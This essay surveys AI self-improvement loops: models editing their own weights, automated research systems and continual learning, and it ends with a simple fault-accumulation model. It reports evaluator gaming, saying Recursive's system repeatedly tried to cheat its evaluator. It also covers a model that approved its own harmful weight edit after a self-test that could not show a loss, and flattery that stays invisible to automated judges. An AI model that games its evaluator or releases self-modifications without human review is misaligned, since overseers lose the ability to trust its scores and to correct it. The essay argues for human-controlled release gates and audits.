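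MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30–50% of its RL team's daily workflow, but doesn't explain how it measured this. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes the code. This work leads to new weights, but researchers still choose the experiments and make the critical decisions.

The company expects a gradual move to full autonomy, with AI coordinating data construction, training, evaluation and other stages without people. As an early test, it entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from an OpenAI benchmark, in three trials of 24 hours each. Across the trials, M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the competitions supplied the problem, the data and the scoring, which a company with a faulty product has to work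 out for itself.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model change its weights directly, with no training run. During a long session, the model receives its own marked answers to practice maths problems and can write Python code that reads and replaces its weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times, either to compare answers with and without an edit or to read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The software blocks any code that computes gradients, so the model has to work out each change by reasoning.

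The model's main fault was that it often ran out of room before finishing an answer, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times. In one session, it compared its average hidden state on 20 answers that finished with the average on 20 that didn't. The difference gave a direction, u, which the model weakened in two weight matrices of an early layer:

new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

The edit reduces the output of the matrix W along the unit vector u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

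Fan and colleagues then added a check. The software set aside 300 practice problems that the model couldn't see and tested each finished edit on 256 of them. The model then decided whether to submit the edit. The table shows all eight sessions with this check, which used a 27-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The accuracy figures come from 490 other problems, with eight answers to each.

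| Session | What the model did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Edited seven layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Edited the last layer | 61.3% |
| 3 to 7 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Edited 48 layers | 63.8% |

The best edit raised the score by 6.6 points by adding 0.5 to a setting that affects how quickly those 48 layers lose information about earlier text. Fewer answers then hit the length limit. The edit probably didn't improve the model's mathematical ability, because 96% of the answers the model finished at the start of one earlier session were already correct.

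Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on each other. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the sessions, but three unrelated edits would score in rising order one time in six, and the first edit's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Smaller models from the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests and withdrew. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't show a loss. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, without the reserved problems, so the results are weak evidence that the ability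 appears at a particular size. They are still a good reason to have a release gate that the model doesn't control.

In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, and the copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model found the matrix, where one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The change to that matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%, but the undamaged model had also altered 19 healthy matrices. On image questions, which the undamaged model had not used in the repair, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

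A company could use such a method to diagnose a fault without a training cluster. Fan and colleagues want developers to evaluate every new version a model makes of itself for both safety and skill, and they want a person to confirm each version before it is used.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop from the start-up Hexo Labs that can change both the scaffold and the model's weights. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the trajectories and either rewrites the scaffold or picks an RL method and starts training a LoRA add-on for gpt-oss-120b. On all three tasks, it began by rewriting the scaffold and switched to training the weights when scores stopped rising.

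| Task | Start | Scaffold only | Scaffold and weights | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a GPU program (microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The legal result looks like the strongest evidence that training the weights helps, but it doesn't show how well the system would handle new cases. The model wrote programs to classify the cases, and during RL the loop scored those programs on the test questions. The other two tasks each have a single fixed target, so they can't show how well the system would handle new cases either.

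On the gene data, the gain that Hebbar and colleagues credit to updating the weights came from two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The scaffold loop never found this step, but an engineer could quickly add it to a scaffold. The GPU program's speedup is harder to explain without the weight updates, because the program ran in less than a tenth of the time achieved by scaffold changes.

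People supplied the tasks and the program that scored the answers. Hebbar and colleagues warn that when the scaffold and the weights adapt to one fixed scorer, they can score well together and still fail when either one changes.

### Automated research on small models

Recursive, a start-up with $650 million in funding, works on automating AI research itself. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks:

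- It trained a small language model in five minutes to a score of 0.9109, where the previous best was 0.9372. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.
- It cut the time to train another small model to a fixed standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- It raised the average score of 235 GPU programs from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is an estimate of the best the hardware can do.

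The first benchmark comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, whose overnight loop kept about 20 of 700 attempted changes. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had since worked on the benchmark together. Recursive's system also beat their best result when it started from a very basic design, reaching 0.9344. Recursive concedes that its system's models may have already learned some of the community's published techniques.

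Recursive picked these benchmarks because they give quick, clear scores. According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of posts on X, the system still tried repeatedly to cheat the evaluator, and strengthening it became part of the work.

In a July talk, Recursive's co-founder Socher (2026) called such results an important milestone but "not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He reserves that term for an AI that recognises its own shortcomings and uses access to its whole training process and scaffold to produce its next version. The system had instead improved other, much smaller models. In the announcement of a computing deal with Amazon the same month, he again described closing the loop as something Recursive was working towards.

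Clauday also summarises a team's report of a larger run, in which a loop trained a 14-billion-weight reasoning model with no person involved. The model scored 0.86 in an NVIDIA contest, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the loop detected that the stand-in score it was optimising had become misleading, and it began making changes that lowered that score but raised the real one. With only the stand-in score to follow, the loop would have kept getting worse. It could detect the problem because the contest provided a second score for comparison.

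In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic built agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers, though people set the problem. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an Anthropic project, apparently this one, closed most of the gap on a benchmark but that the method didn't carry over to production.

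It is uncertain how much of any speed record carries over to real training. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models in a similar contest, and some of the runs lasted eight days. The company is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work in real training.

### xAI and learning from users on X

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has made a broader statement about learning from use. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI said that thanks to millions of users there it could "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News reported. This describes users exposing faults and the company responding. It gives no schedule for the updates and doesn't claim that they happen automatically.

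Elon Musk blamed the episode partly on users' influence, saying Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". A loop that trained on those conversations without review could have made the fault worse.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the answers to the five questions for these cases and two from earlier sections: Cursor's live training of Composer and the text games that Dong and colleagues used.

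| Case | What changed | Who chose the goal | Who judged success | Who approved release | Gains on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Weights | Cursor | Users' reactions, through a reward that engineers designed | Tests; any human role unpublished | Small gains with live users |
| Dong and colleagues | Weights | Researchers | The games' responses | No release gate | Tested on the same types of game |
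| MiniMax M2.7 | Scaffold and sampling settings | MiniMax | Internal tests | M2.7 kept or reversed each change; no release described | Not reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Weights | Researchers | Automatic marking | The model submitted edits; no release | Yes, on similar maths problems |
| Hebbar and colleagues | Scaffold and LoRA weights | Researchers | A fixed scoring program | No release | Not shown |
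| Recursive | Training code and GPU programs | Recursive | Benchmark scores and checks for cheating | People published the results | Held on a different GPU, not on a new task |
| 14-billion-weight model | Weights | Contest organisers | Contest score and a stand-in | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wen and colleagues | Method for training a model | Researchers | Benchmark score | No release | Apparently not in production |
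| Grok | Model | xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

People chose the goal in every case. The loops that ran longest without help also had a quick automatic score, which few user requests come with. Composer comes closest to a complete cycle because it has real users, new weights and frequent releases, but engineers had to repair its reward twice.

Agents do worse when they have to design more of the solution themselves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that only five of 39 configurations in the Meta-Agent Challenge beat a simple agent that an engineer had built, and that the same instructions could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next.

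### The rumour that laboratories had solved continual learning

Continual learning means learning from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. In early January 2026, an X account called iruletheworldmo spread a claim that AI labs had solved it. The claim reached LessWrong, where one reader took it seriously because a well-known researcher had linked to it.

Others rejected the claim, partly because the account was notorious for inventing stories. They also argued that a company with a full solution would be under great pressure to sell it, perhaps as a remote worker costing more than $10,000 a month. Another reader weakened this second argument by pointing out that a company could keep its best system secret and raise money on lesser ones. One suggestion was that laboratories might have versions that worked internally under constant supervision, but readers saw no reason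 to think anyone had a system that could learn unattended.

Company leaders have been optimistic in public without claiming success. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", as quoted in Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Karpathy estimated that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the missing ability was a major bottleneck.

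Douglas's forecast still looks early, given how few tasks the best system finished in the *Continual Learning Exam*.

### Can separate skills replace learning on the job?

A closed loop might not need continual learning in that sense, because it could find a missing skill, build training tasks for it, and release a model that has it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training skills into a model one by one is no substitute for learning on the job.

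Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel objects that the task depends on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next task depends on something else. A person picks up hundreds of such skills from a few explanations and some practice, but building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

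He also argues that companies' spending on teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job, in which case AI that can do most jobs is not close.

One reply is that companies need to give models only the skills of an AI researcher, because those models could then discover how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that a company with this plan would not need to teach models to make slides. But a company also needs income while it does the research, so training on slides is weak evidence of what it expects. The evidence on automated research is mixed. Models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a method, but they already lead some of the research at Anthropic.

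A second reply is that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees when the skill is using a browser or terminal, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

A reader's response to the essay takes the argument further by treating all the copies of a model as one learner. This collective would read its own trajectories, talk to customers, decide which skill was missing, build the training tasks and update the model. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, it could learn many jobs faster than people do because tens of thousands of copies would be working at once. The reader admits that this fails for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise 1,000 times.

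The collective is the cycle of release and retraining with no people in it. It would be well suited to fixing faults that many customers share, such as a coding assistant's mistakes with empty lists. It doesn't solve the problem in the macrophage example, because one laboratory produces too few slides to train on, and what the model learns there may be wrong for another laboratory. Stored notes could help somewhat, though in Tablan and colleagues' experiment they did little for new problems.

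Transformer also quotes two writers who doubt that the lack of continual learning matters so much. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger systems will need no special method to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. Both could be right even if Patel's laboratory still has to correct its assistant by hand.

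Bing Liu, the textbook author, sets a higher standard for human-level learning. A system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting earlier learning. In every case in the table, people did at least the work of identifying the problem.

### An illustrative model: where failures settle

Suppose a company does close the loop. A simple model with invented numbers shows what decides how good the product can get. Let F be the number of distinct faults in the current version. Each round fixes a fraction f of them and introduces r new ones:

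F after the round = (1 − f) × F + r

The number stops changing when a round fixes as many faults as it adds, so that f × F = r. Faults therefore settle at:

F = r / f

If a model starts with 1,000 faults, and each round fixes 40% and adds 60, the count falls to 660 after one round and 456 after two. It then levels off at 60/0.4 = 150. Monthly rounds would get close to 150 in ten months and five-hour rounds in about two days, but faster rounds alone would not bring the count below 150.

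| Loop | f | r | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 60 | 216 | 150 | 150 |
| Finds more faults | 0.6 | 60 | 109 | 100 | 100 |
| Causes fewer regressions | 0.4 | 20 | 124 | 50 | 50 |
| Small, hasty updates | 0.1 | 30 | 713 | 385 | 300 |

The last row shows how updating faster can give worse results. Each update adds half as many faults as in the starting case, but the share of faults it fixes is only a quarter as large, perhaps because five hours of data contain too few examples of most problems.

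Updating more often does help with faults caused by outside changes, such as a change to a software library, but only up to a point. Suppose each update adds 60 faults and outside changes add two a day. With f at 0.4, the number of faults settles at 300 with monthly updates, 155 with daily updates and 151 with updates every five hours.

### What would lower the floor

The fraction f is the product of three shares: the share of faults the loop finds, the share of those for which it gets a correct example, and the share of those that training then fixes. If these are 50%, 90% and 90%, f is about 0.4. Finding 75% of the faults would raise it to about 0.6.

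Software can do most of this work for code that crashes, but for legal advice f stays low until a lawyer reads some of the answers. Better models could raise f by recognising more mistakes. Information from outside the model would help too, such as an airline's booking record or a correction from someone who knows the answer.

Replay and KL penalties reduce r. A release gate can also help, but only if it picks out the bad updates. A gate that blocked half of all updates at random would halve both f and r, so the floor would stay at 150 and the loop would take longer to reach it. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi's optimiser is more selective because it rejects every change that breaks a known task.

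The calculation so far assumes that a fault missed in one round is just as likely to be found in the next, but this isn't true of all faults. If users enjoy flattery and the judge model scores it highly, the loop may never detect it as a fault. Suppose 10% of the 60 new faults in each round are invisible to the loop. The visible ones settle at 54/0.4 = 135, but the hidden ones grow by six every round. After 100 rounds there are 600 hidden faults, while the company's measurements still indicate that the product has stopped getting worse.

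That would take more than eight years on a monthly cycle but three weeks on a five-hour cycle. If people audited the model after every 20 rounds and removed half of the hidden faults each time, the number of faults would eventually rise to 240 before each audit and fall to 120 after it. On the five-hour cycle, people who can recognise faults that the loop's judge can't would have to audit the model about every four days.
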